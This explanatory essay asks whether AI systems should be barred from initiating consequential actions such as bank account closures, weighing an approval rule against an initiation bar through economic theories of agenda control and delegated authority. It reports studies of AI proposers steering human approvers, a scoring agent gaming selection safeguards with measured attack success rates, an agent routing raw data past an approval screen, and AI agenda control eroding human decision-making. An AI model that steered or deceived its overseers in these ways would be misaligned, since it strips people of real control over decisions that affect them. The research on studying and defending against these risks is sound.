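# Whether AI systems should be barred from initiating certain actions even when a person approves them afterwards

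## What it means to initiate an action and what it means to approve one

Initiating an action means putting a specific action forward for decision, by proposing it, requesting it or opening a formal process. Approving an action means accepting it before anyone or anything carries it out. AI systems now take part in decisions that can make a person lose money, a job or a bank account, and many of the rules that govern these systems are approval rules. An approval rule lets an AI system initiate an action but requires a person to approve it before it takes effect. An initiation bar would be stricter. It would prohibit the system from initiating certain categories of action, even if a person were ready to approve them.

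The two rules sound similar, and in many offices they would produce the same forms with the same signatures. Seeing where they differ requires dividing a decision into steps, and economists have had a method for doing this since the 1980s.

### The steps of a decision

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why organisations survive when the people who run them bear little of the financial result. They begin by dividing the decision process into four steps:

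- initiation, the generation of proposals for using resources or structuring contracts;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to go ahead with;
- implementation, the execution of the ratified decisions;
- monitoring, the measurement of how the decision-makers performed, with rewards to match.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

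Their hypothesis is that where managers do not bear most of the consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive give management and control of those decisions to different people. For example, a plant manager who knows the machines proposes buying a new one, and a superior who knows them less well ratifies or refuses the purchase. A board of directors does the same for top managers' proposals. This lets people use knowledge that is hard to pass on, without anyone controlling a decision alone from start to finish. In a small firm whose owner also has the relevant knowledge, one person can carry out all four steps.

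Fama and Jensen wrote about people, who have interests of their own, but it still makes sense to ask who is responsible for each step of a decision when one party is a machine. *Separation of Ownership and Control* builds on an older idea, that anyone who delegates a decision loses something when the delegate chooses differently than they would have. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but its choices still differ from those the person it works for would have made. Nobody can write an objective down completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. It may also act on information that the person never saw and would have rejected.

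Approval is close to ratification, but Fama and Jensen's ratifier chooses among initiatives, while a person who approves a machine's proposal may have only one to accept or refuse. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that whoever controls which alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right of final approval. This influence is called agenda control.

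### Proposing and commanding

Software needs a further distinction, because the program that proposes an action may also be able to carry it out. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes proposal authority from command authority. Proposal authority is the ability to create or submit a request for an action, including its target, parameters and timing. Command authority is the ability to turn a request or decision into an instruction to an execution boundary, the component that can still accept or refuse it before the change occurs.

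In this account, authorisation and approval come between a request and a command. Authorisation settles whether the rules permit a request, while approval affirms one concrete request. The sequence has five stages: a request comes in, it receives authorisation or approval, a command goes out, the command reaches the boundary as an attempt, and the change either occurs or does not. Different actors may carry out different stages, or a single process may carry out all of them at once.

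In this scheme, "authority" means power over which outcomes are reachable, whether or not the holder ought to have it. A legitimate service and an attacker who controls the same command path therefore both have command authority. Wu and colleagues group proposal and command together as initiating authority, but they do not treat initiation as inherently unsafe, because a system that can propose an action and issue the command for it still cannot bring it about if someone else controls an indispensable step. The two powers need to be kept separate here because an approval rule lets the system propose an action and makes everything after the proposal wait for a person, while an initiation bar removes the system's authority to propose it.

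### Closing a bank account

Suppose a bank's AI system concludes that the bank should close a customer's account. Banks already do something similar. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, gives an example in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). A large bank wanted to find money mules, customers whose accounts pass criminal proceeds along. Its monitoring system gives a customer a risk score or compares the customer's behaviour with known patterns, and the bank can respond with a due diligence review, a report of unusual activity or controls on payments. The machine-learning model rated 42% of customers as high-risk where older rules had rated them medium. The bank escalated 70% of these for investigation and ended its relationship with 40%, though the case study doesn't make clear whether that is 40% of everyone the model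 re-rated or of those under investigation.

A closure is serious for the customer, and some legal systems treat it that way. UK rules for contracts made from 28 April 2026 provide for at least 90 days' notice when a payment provider ends an open-ended contract, with reasons specific enough for the customer to understand (DLA Piper, 2025).

There are at least five ways to divide the work between the system and an officer in the bank's compliance department.

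In the plainest case, the officer has already decided, perhaps after a call from a colleague, to close the account. The officer asks for the closure, and the system prepares it by retrieving the balance, working out the notice period and drafting the letter. This splits Fama and Jensen's usual pairing of initiation and implementation, since a person initiates and a machine does much of the implementing.

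Alternatively, the system messages the officer first but includes only facts. It reports that twelve transfers arrived in nine days from senders with no evident connection, that each went abroad within the hour, and that the customer's registered address matches that of three dissolved companies. The message does not mention closing the account. The officer reads it, considers telephoning the customer or capping the payments, then opens a closure case.

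Suppose the same message ended instead with a recommendation to close the account on suspicion of money laundering and send notice on Monday, with a draft attached. That would be a proposal, because it names the action, the target and the main terms and leaves someone free to accept or refuse. Nothing happens to the account until the officer has read the same twelve transfers and approved.

Under a standing mandate, the officer takes no part in the individual case. The bank has decided in advance that the system may close any account above a certain risk score and below a certain balance, and this account meets both conditions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a mandate as an authorisation that sets what an agent may do on a person's behalf and that the person can revoke. The Hong Kong bank appears to use something similar when deciding whether to accept new customers.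 Its application engine sorts applicants into pass, reject and review, and the case study mentions human assessment only for the review group.

Finally, the system may close the account without authority from anyone, either in advance or on the day. This can happen even if nobody has made it a policy. If the system holds working credentials for the bank's account ledger, it has command authority in Wu and colleagues' sense, regardless of the rules in the staff manual.

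### What each rule allows

An initiation bar can take a milder or a harsher form. A formal bar lets the system supply information and leaves the opening of the process to a person. A strict bar forbids the system to suggest the action at all. Applied to the closure, the rules come out like this:

| Arrangement | Who initiates | Approval rule | Formal bar | Strict bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person asks for the closure and the system prepares it | Person | Allows | Allows | Allows |
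| The system supplies facts and a person opens the case | Person | Allows | Allows | Allows, if the facts carry no suggestion of closure |
| The system proposes closure and a person approves | System | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| The system closes the account within a standing mandate | System | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| The system closes the account alone | System | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

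The condition in the strict bar's column is harder to apply than it looks. Another bank in the HKMA's case studies scores customers from 0 (lowest risk) to 1 (highest). A score of 0.97 is information, but if officers close nearly every account that scores that high, it is also a fairly clear hint to close the account. Borderline cases like this affect whether anyone could enforce a bar.

The standing mandate fails an approval rule as well as both bars, because nobody at the bank proposed closing this customer's account and nobody accepted the closure before it happened. One might object to the mandate's row because a person started the process by setting the limits, but those limits describe a class of accounts, not this particular one.

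Whether a system has initiated an action also depends on which action the rule names. When an alert automatically opens a due diligence review, the system has initiated the review but not an account closure, even if many reviews end in one. A bank could bar its system from initiating closures and still let it open any number of reviews.

Some restrictions can be mistaken for bars on initiating actions. Claude Duet, an agent app that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026, follows an approval rule: it requests permission before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything. Trading securities and moving money between accounts stay restricted "even with user approval", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. That restriction is stricter than an approval rule, but it limits only what the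 agent may carry out, so an agent could comply with it and still suggest trades. Dual control, the banking practice in which one person enters an action and a different person approves it, is a separate requirement that can be added to any of these rules.

### The question

The two sides disagree about only two rows of the table. Those rows are easiest to compare if both involve the same system, the same twelve transfers and the same officer, who has the time and the authority to say no. In both cases the system has done the analysis, and the account stays open unless the officer decides otherwise. The only difference is whether the officer or the system first proposed closing the account. The question is what, if anything, is protected by having a person open the case on the system's facts rather than approve the system's proposal.

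Existing ways of classifying AI systems can overlook the difference between supplying facts and proposing an action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale of autonomy from A0, where a system only observes, to A4, where it can delegate authority to other agents. At A1, a system may analyse, explain, recommend or formulate proposals, as long as it cannot itself cause a consequential effect. A message that only reports facts and a message that proposes an action therefore both fall under A1. At A2, the system can proceed with an action once a person has approved it. The scale measures how independently an action can go forward, which hardly depends on who thought of it.

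*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) comes closer to this distinction. It separates direction-setting, such as choosing research questions and experiments, from authorisation, which means approving go/no-go decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects. It says people at the leading AI companies still do both, though the companies may soon begin to delegate them. But direction-setting is broader than initiation, because a person can direct a bank's fraud work for years without proposing to close any particular account.

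Public assurances of human review can leave unclear whether a person or a system initiated the action. ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by the American Bankers Association, stated that no algorithm decides to close an account without human review. A bank could keep that promise whether its system only reports facts or proposes every closure. *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, an AlgorithmWatch investigation with the news agency AFP, describes a bank that blocked the accounts of a small remittance business in Spain and at first denied using AI to enforce closures. After reporters obtained compliance documents showing automated detection of suspicious operations, the bank said that algorithms did play a part in decisions but a person always had the final say. AlgorithmWatch could not establish whether an algorithm had caused the closure, and a person could have had the final say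 whether or not an algorithm initiated it.

The newest agents have made this question practical. When a program runs only on request, a person takes the first step by default. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and determine how and when to act across many sessions. With OpenAI's Dots, released in September 2026, users set goals and boundaries and the agent works out what happens next, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls an agent "a one-time instruction that keeps running". The stretches of work are also long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that they have a predicted 50% chance of completing, and METR now warns that its current tasks give unreliable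 results above 16 hours. Before doing anything, such an agent has to settle whether the situation calls for action at all, when, and in what form, which Ferreira calls the "activation problem". A bank that gives an agent the goal of keeping fraud losses down has not asked it to close any particular account. By the time a proposal to close one customer's account reaches the officer, the last human instruction may be weeks old and may never have mentioned closing accounts.

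## The case for reserving initiation to people

The case for an initiation bar is that the power to refuse protects people less than supporters of an approval rule think. Under such a rule, the compliance officer can refuse any closure the system proposes, but a proposer can steer someone who is free to say no. The party with more information makes most of the decisions in practice, whoever signs them. People who only respond to proposals may also lose the ability to decide without one. Much of this reasoning comes from economists who wrote about school budgets, legislatures and firms and did not mention AI.

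### Steering someone who can refuse

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled the kind of referendum that many American school districts hold on their budgets. A board or bureau proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's figure or zero. Nobody can put a rival budget on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposing body the agenda setter and assume that it wants the largest budget that will pass. It may want this in good faith, as when a school superintendent believes that extra spending is good for the community.

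Suppose, as a simple case, that a bank can set its controls on customers' payments anywhere on a scale of strictness, and they are now at 0. The compliance officer thinks 4 would be best, and considers controls that are too strict as bad as controls that are too lax by the same amount. The bank's AI system proposes a level, which the officer accepts or refuses. If the officer refuses, the controls stay at 0. The system's objective is best met at 10.

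The officer accepts any level up to 8, because none of these is further from 4 than 0 is. (At exactly 8 the officer is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes.) A system that can predict this proposes 8, and the officer accepts but gains nothing. Any level between 0 and 8 would have been better for the officer, who was free to refuse throughout.

If the controls start at −2, perhaps because a filter has failed, refusing is worse for the officer. The starting point is now 6 away from the officer's ideal, so the officer will accept anything up to 10, and the system gets its maximum.

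| Level after a refusal | Highest level the officer accepts | The system's proposal | Officer's distance from 4, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1, then 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4, then 4 |
| −2 | 10 | 10 | 6, then 6 |
| −4 | 12 | 10 | 8, then 6 |

The officer gains only in the last row, where the starting point is so bad that the officer would accept an outcome even worse than the 10 the system reaches.

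Romer and Rosenthal's general result is that the setter gets more when the fallback is worse. In their example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will approve spending on the new one, although on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a sum that every one of them would rather reduce. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the result in Oregon, where school districts could levy a certain amount without a vote, and a formula tied that amount to the district's spending in 1916. Voters in districts that spent little in 1916 therefore had a very low fallback, and the model predicts that those districts would now spend more than otherwise similar ones.

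The fallback in fraud work is often bad too. If an officer refuses to close a suspected money mule's account, it may stay open over a weekend while transfers keep arriving. Closure looks acceptable by comparison, even to an officer who would have preferred to phone the customer or cap the payments had either been offered.

A proposer who can come back with further proposals may do better still. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied an agenda setter who makes proposals in real time, choosing each one after seeing how the last vote went. Whichever policy wins a vote becomes the default for the next round, and the default after the final round takes effect. Their opening example has four policies and can arise with as few as three voters, who might rank the policies like this:

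| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, which all three voters prefer to w. The setter can still get them to w in three rounds by first proposing y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z, then x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x.

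This happens even when voters look ahead. In the first round, they can work out that passing y eventually leads to w, while rejecting y leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite policy if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every other policy there is some alternative that the setter and a majority both prefer. In the standard model of voting over policies with three or more dimensions, almost every arrangement of preferences meets this condition. A setter facing a narrower question can therefore gain by bundling it with another.

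The theorem applies much more to a board or a credit committee than to a lone officer. It relies on majority preferences that run in a circle, which one person with consistent preferences does not have. On the scale of payment controls, a second round of proposals would not help the system, because once the controls stand at 8 the officer refuses anything higher. The theorem also requires the rounds to end, and Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the setter.

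The best reply to the steering argument is that it relies on strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Two assumptions matter most here. First, the proposer and the approver must want different things. If the system's objective peaked at 5 instead of 10, it would propose 5, and the result would be 1 away from the officer's ideal instead of 4. Second, the approver must be unable to amend the proposal. An officer who can cross out 8 and write 4 gets 4, and bank staff can usually edit a draft or ask for alternatives. On this reply, giving the approver a right to amend would remedy steering, and the system could go on proposing.

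Researchers can partly measure how far an AI system's recommendations diverge from what its users want. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested whether a change of context, such as a crisis or competitive pressure, could reverse the recommendations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 20 management decisions with two options each. Alignment, the training that fits a model to values its vendor has chosen, made Meta's Llama much less able to change its recommendation. The commercial models were at least comparably rigid. In a separate ranking task, alignment also changed which stakeholders ranked first.

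Park calculates how far a model must move from its usual behaviour to reverse a recommendation, using nats, a unit for the distance between probability distributions. A model that recommends its default option 90% of the time must move about 0.51 nats. At 99% the figure is 1.61, and at 99.9% it is 2.76. The gap between 4 and 10 can therefore exist even though the system has no interests of its own, and the bank may be unable to close it because it can adjust its prompts and workflow but cannot retrain the vendor's model. Park's evidence shows that divergence is possible, but not how much of it a bank would meet, because the scenarios were constructed and some of the rigidity is there for safety.

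### Who holds the information

A right to amend is of little use to an officer who doesn't know the alternatives. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a theory around this problem. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but often has good reason not to.

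In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows what the projects are worth, and for each of them at least one project would be very bad. Each may then learn the value of every project or learn nothing. If the principal learns the values, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns them, the agent recommends their own favourite and the principal accepts it, because choosing blindly could leave her with something much worse. If neither learns anything, they carry out no project.

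If the principal learns the values with probability 0.1 and the agent with probability 0.9, independently, the principal picks her own project 10% of the time. The agent's choice goes through when the agent knows the values and the principal doesn't, which happens 81% of the time ((1 − 0.1) × 0.9). In the remaining 9% of cases neither knows them, and there is no project. The principal keeps her formal authority throughout, and each time she rubber-stamps a recommendation she is doing the best she can with what she knows. Training her to be more alert would change this only if it also gave her more information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a compliance officer with a long queue faces both.

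Park applies the same distinction to AI. Earlier software supplied predictions, which managers used as one input among several, whereas language models propose actions and give reasons for them. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

The reply is that the principal is still better off with the agent. Suppose her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth 0.5B to her on average. Ignoring the effort of gathering information, she expects 0.1B from her own choices and 0.81 × 0.5B from the agent's. The total is about 0.5B, compared with 0.1B without the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's account, loss of control is a drawback that an organisation may sensibly accept.

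Supporters of a formal bar can reply that it does not deprive the officer of the system's information. If the system had to report what it knew about every option and recommend none, the principal could pick her own favourite whenever either of them had learned the values. That happens 91% of the time, and her expected payoff rises from about 0.5B to 0.91B. One of the model's main reasons for delegating is that a human agent might stop investigating if the principal always took the information and chose for herself, but software does not need to be motivated in that way.

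However, this gain comes from the full report, and a bank could require the same report under an approval rule and let the system add its recommendation at the end. It would take experiments with real reviewers to find out whether the recommendation would then undo the benefit. An overloaded officer also cannot read all the information the system has, so a person or a system has to shorten the report and, in doing so, choose what the officer sees.

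### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Selection can mislead a reviewer even when every option is genuine and every fact is accurate. Suppose the options' true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reviewer judges each option with an error that follows the same distribution and is independent of the true value. The system shows the reviewer whichever option will look best.

An option usually comes out on top partly because it is good and partly because the reviewer happens to overrate it. If the system picks from 5 options, the one it shows looks worth about 1.6 on average and is really worth about 0.8. If it picks from 100, the one it shows looks worth about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8. Half of the apparent value is error in both cases because, under the distributions assumed here, the option's quality and the reviewer's error contribute equally.

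Both sides can use these figures. The wider search finds an option worth more than twice as much, but it also more than doubles the amount by which the reviewer overrates it. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm the action does. Suppose closing an account does harm worth 2.5 on the same scale. A reviewer who trusts appearances will wrongly approve the typical winner from 100 options, which is worth only 1.8, and rightly refuse the typical winner from 5. If the harm is worth 1, the same reviewer will approve both, but only the winner from 100 is worth more than the harm.

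An initiation bar would not remove the effect, because a person who thinks of five options and picks the most appealing will overrate it too, though by less. Under these assumptions, a reviewer could also correct for the effect by halving every apparent value, which would be right on average whether the system had searched 5 options or 100. The bank could also change what the system selects for. If the system could measure true values accurately and picked the best of 100 options by that measure, the winner would both be worth and appear to be worth about 2.5. The overstatement arises because the system picks options for how they will look to the reviewer, so it is a particular danger for systems trained on human approval.

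The calculation treats the reviewer's errors as accidents, but a capable system might be able to cause them. In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory, define selection power as the capacity to influence an outcome by shaping the possible options, controlling which of them reach the decision-maker and framing the reasons for each. They argue that in many regulated fields where actions are irreversible, selection power is often a larger source of risk than poor reasoning or misaligned objectives. They are particularly concerned about a failure they call cosmetic alignment, in which every option presented passes every check but the results still drift away from what the institution intended. An example would be a system that proposed only lawful, well-documented account closures and never a cap on payments.

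The threat model assumes a non-malicious agent that will use any freedom it has to score higher on its objective. The agent knows all the rules, can simulate the person who will decide, and adapts from one run to the next. It cannot break encryption, tamper with the source of randomness or rewrite the rules. The model excludes collusion between agents and corruption of the human decision-maker.

The design they tested takes most of the selecting away from the agent. A fixed program generates more candidates than the decision needs. The agent scores them and must write reasons for and against each. A second program outside the agent's control removes candidates that break a rule or score too low, keeps some variety among the rest, and draws the final few by a weighted lottery. A last check blocks options that lack the required disclosures and shuffles the order of the rest. The tests covered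 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and quarterly business reviews, and the candidates in every task were AI agents for financial work. The researchers ran five attacks against the full design and against twelve variants, most of which removed or altered a single safeguard.

| Attack by the scoring agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating the scores of favoured candidates | 83.3% |
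| Placing every score just above the cut-off | 74.8% |
| Varying scores to probe the lottery | 34.4% |
| Writing more reasons for a candidate than against it | 30.0% |
| Trying to influence the order of presentation | 0% |

An attack counted as successful if it biased what the decision-maker would see without triggering a block. With every safeguard in place, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time. Removing the variety rule raised this to 57.3%, while removing any other single safeguard left it between 45% and 50%. In two variants, the researchers tightened the requirements until no candidate could pass, so the attacks failed but legitimate candidates were blocked too. In the full design, the most favoured candidate reached the decision-maker in more than 81% of runs on average. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that their design prevents the agent from guaranteeing an outcome but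 leaves it with considerable influence.

These figures are indicative and come from a small pool of candidates, with few runs per configuration. No people took part, and the researchers did not test a conventional system for comparison, so the tests cannot show how much the design improves on ordinary practice. They also included no attack in which the agent omits options, the main danger in the steering argument, because the design doesn't let the agent generate options.

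The tests do suggest a weakness in a formal bar. The agent could only score and explain candidates, not choose them or decide which ones went forward, yet it still had considerable influence over what got through. A formal bar would likewise let the bank's system keep scoring customers. If scores alone can steer an officer, only a strict bar that also covered risk scores would prevent this.

### Losing the ability to decide

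The third argument would still apply even if every proposal were honest and every approval correct. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) are concerned with whether people will still be able to shape collective outcomes at all. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

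A small committee illustrates what such measures detect. If five people decide by majority vote, any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, which makes ten possible coalitions. If an AI system with a vote replaces one person, only four of the ten are entirely human. With two AI members, only one is entirely human. With three, the remaining people cannot form a majority without an AI vote, while the AI systems have a majority on their own. No single replacement looks like a handover of power, and each could be justified by the quality of the system's votes.

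Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. The second, human disenfranchisement, is a fall in the number of people who hold decision-making roles. The third, AI agenda control, could leave the committee with the same five human members and ten human coalitions, but they would be choosing among options the system had selected. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

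In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this. AI systems would be in control and would have to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The loss of skills bears most directly on initiation. An officer who has spent ten years accepting and refusing proposed closures has had practice at judging cases, but perhaps none at noticing that a customer needs attention or thinking of what the bank might do about it.

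Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect an approver's skills to fade, because a good proposer makes it reasonable for her to stop studying the options. The more often the agent (the proposer) knows the right answer, and the closer the agent's aims are to those of the principal (the approver), the less the principal gains by finding out for herself. If their aims coincide and the agent knows the options' values 90% of the time, learning those values is worth only a tenth of what it would be worth if the principal worked alone.

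*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends this reasoning from one approver to a whole society. In its model, a successful decision combines general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of the particular case. An AI agent that supplies good information reduces each person's incentive to learn. Because shared knowledge depends on individuals continuing to learn, it declines even though each person has chosen sensibly. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the research, explains that this process can have a tipping point. When agentic AI is very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better information. This is a problem for anyone who would relax the rules as systems improve, because the systems that seem safest to rely on do the most long-run harm.

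In the same model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, so the argument gives no reason to object to every machine proposal. The model is also a theory about incentives and does not estimate how quickly the skills of, say, a fraud team would decline.

The argument from lost skills to an initiation bar has a further difficulty. An officer who opens a case because the system has laid out twelve suspicious transfers has formally initiated it, but has had little practice at finding a money mule. Officers would get that practice every time if they had to write down a view of the case before seeing the system's proposal, and an approval rule can include this requirement. Boudreaux told RAND that he similarly sets out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He also said that AI has increased his agency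 in many ways, since he can now write apps and build simulations that he never expected to be able to make.

### What the authors recommend

None of these authors recommends barring AI systems from initiating actions. Moon and Boudreaux come closest. They want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They also recommend testing whether AI systems are shaping the alternatives that reach people, monitoring over the long term who belongs to decisive coalitions, and checking whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose, and he mentions warning signs such as how often people override a recommendation and how much time they have to decide.

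A participation threshold is weaker than a bar on AI initiation because an approval rule can satisfy it. If no account can be closed without the officer's consent, the officer belongs to every coalition that can close one, even if the system proposes every closure. Tests for agenda control would be more likely to detect this pattern, but they would measure the system's influence without prohibiting its proposals.

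De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz would have a fixed program, not the agent, generate the options, so their design restricts the agent without reserving the first step for a person. Park offers diagnostics that an organisation can use to find out which recommendations a vendor's model can make.

Romer and Rosenthal suggest changing what happens after a refusal. They warned that zero-base budgeting, which would end a public programme's funding unless legislators renewed it, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. They thought a fallback above zero would control spending on important programmes better. A bank could apply the same idea by temporarily capping payments whenever an officer refuses to close an account, so that refusal no longer leaves the account unrestricted. On the scale of payment controls, raising the fallback from 0 to 3 lowers the system's best acceptable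 proposal from 8 to 5, while the system still makes the first move.

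## The case for letting AI systems propose and people decide

Opponents of barring AI systems from initiating certain actions can accept that whoever makes a proposal influences the result. Organisations have long dealt with that influence by having someone else make the decision. If people decide badly, these opponents would rather improve how they decide than block useful proposals. Other opponents would also drop the approval requirement for most actions and have people set limits in advance.

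### A proposer and a separate approver

Banks use dual control because they can't assume that whoever enters a payment is careful or honest. Fama and Jensen's split between managing and controlling decisions serves a similar purpose. An approval rule for AI follows the same pattern, with a machine proposing the action.

Designers of software for AI agents have adopted this division between proposing and deciding. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends that different parties propose, decide and execute, so that no single component can turn an error into an action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for the software that governs a company's agents, applies the idea to permanently blocking a bank account. An agent can initiate the block, but it only takes effect if a person approves it. If nobody answers in time, the software cancels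 the request or keeps it on hold.

On this view, it matters little whether a person or an AI system makes the proposal. If a second person's check is good enough for proposals from a junior analyst, who may be tired, ambitious or bribed by a money launderer, it should be good enough for an AI system's.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because an AI system has no job to lose. A bank can dismiss, sue or question a human proposer, which gives an analyst a reason to drop a flimsy case before anyone else sees it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that it can be hard to say who should answer for an agent, since different companies may train the model, build the system and deploy it. The paper argues that the EU's AI Act assumes clearer roles and more stable systems than agents involve.

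There are rough substitutes for firing or suing an AI system. A customer who loses an account can sue the bank whoever proposed the closure, and the bank can retrain, restrict or replace its system. But a correction may not last. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude lost money at first, selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. It did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

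An AI system may be easier to question about its decisions than a person. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. For the suspected money mule, the system might record that it would not have proposed closing the account if the customer's registered address had not matched that of three dissolved companies. An auditor can remove the match from the file and run the case again, several times if the system's answers vary. If the system still proposes closure, the stated reason was wrong. An auditor can't rerun a human analyst's decision this way. Lumbroso claims only that a second reader should be able to predict from the record what the system will do when the facts change, not that the test recovers what the system really computed.

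Even with a truthful record, nobody has anything at stake in a proposal made by an AI system. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* therefore makes a person answerable for every act. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, likewise requires an identifiable person to authorise high-risk decisions, such as transfers of funds, because final responsibility cannot pass to an automated executor. This leaves the approver with more of the responsibility. When an analyst proposes closing a bank account and an officer approves, both have something to lose if the closure is baseless, but when an AI system proposes it, only the officer does, unless the bank adds a second approver.

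### Making approval harder to give

Much depends on whether approvers understand what they approve, and many do not. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of the agent's behaviour as partial or absent. One approved an action expecting a certain result, but the agent did something else. Lumbroso points out that a person can satisfy any rule that requires only a yes or a no without understanding the action at all.

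In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk from December 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that AI systems should have to ask a person before taking any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay". The AI system might first have to teach the person the background and quiz them on it. Schulman's examples of consequential actions were transactions above a certain value and decisions that seriously affect someone, such as firing them. Closing a person's bank account would presumably also qualify.

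Schulman's suggested rule moves the burden of making sure a proposal is understood from the officer who approves it to the AI system that makes it. An ordinary approval rule lets an officer sign without understanding the case for a proposal, but under Schulman's rule the system doesn't have approval until the officer understands that case.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an idea of what such a quiz could contain. Before seeing the answers, reviewers predict which resources an action will affect, find the way to reverse it, and locate the evidence for the system's claim. In the bank, the officer might have to name the standing payments that will fail after the closure, explain how to reopen the account, and pick out the transfers that the suspicion is based on.

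Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". He said it would slow everything down, which would create strong pressure to abandon it. He worried most that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing things they ought to be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. These objections are stronger against an initiation bar, which would also require a regulator or manager to list the restricted actions and would stop AI systems from even proposing them.

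Schulman's version is also open to the steering argument, because the proposer writes the lesson and the quiz. An officer could learn everything about the proposed closure and pass with full marks without ever hearing that the bank could have capped the payments instead. The quiz would have to ask about alternatives, and someone other than the system would have to choose them.

Experiments suggest that approval can be improved, within limits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows. The researchers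 split 80 volunteers evenly among four approval screens, and each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
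| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
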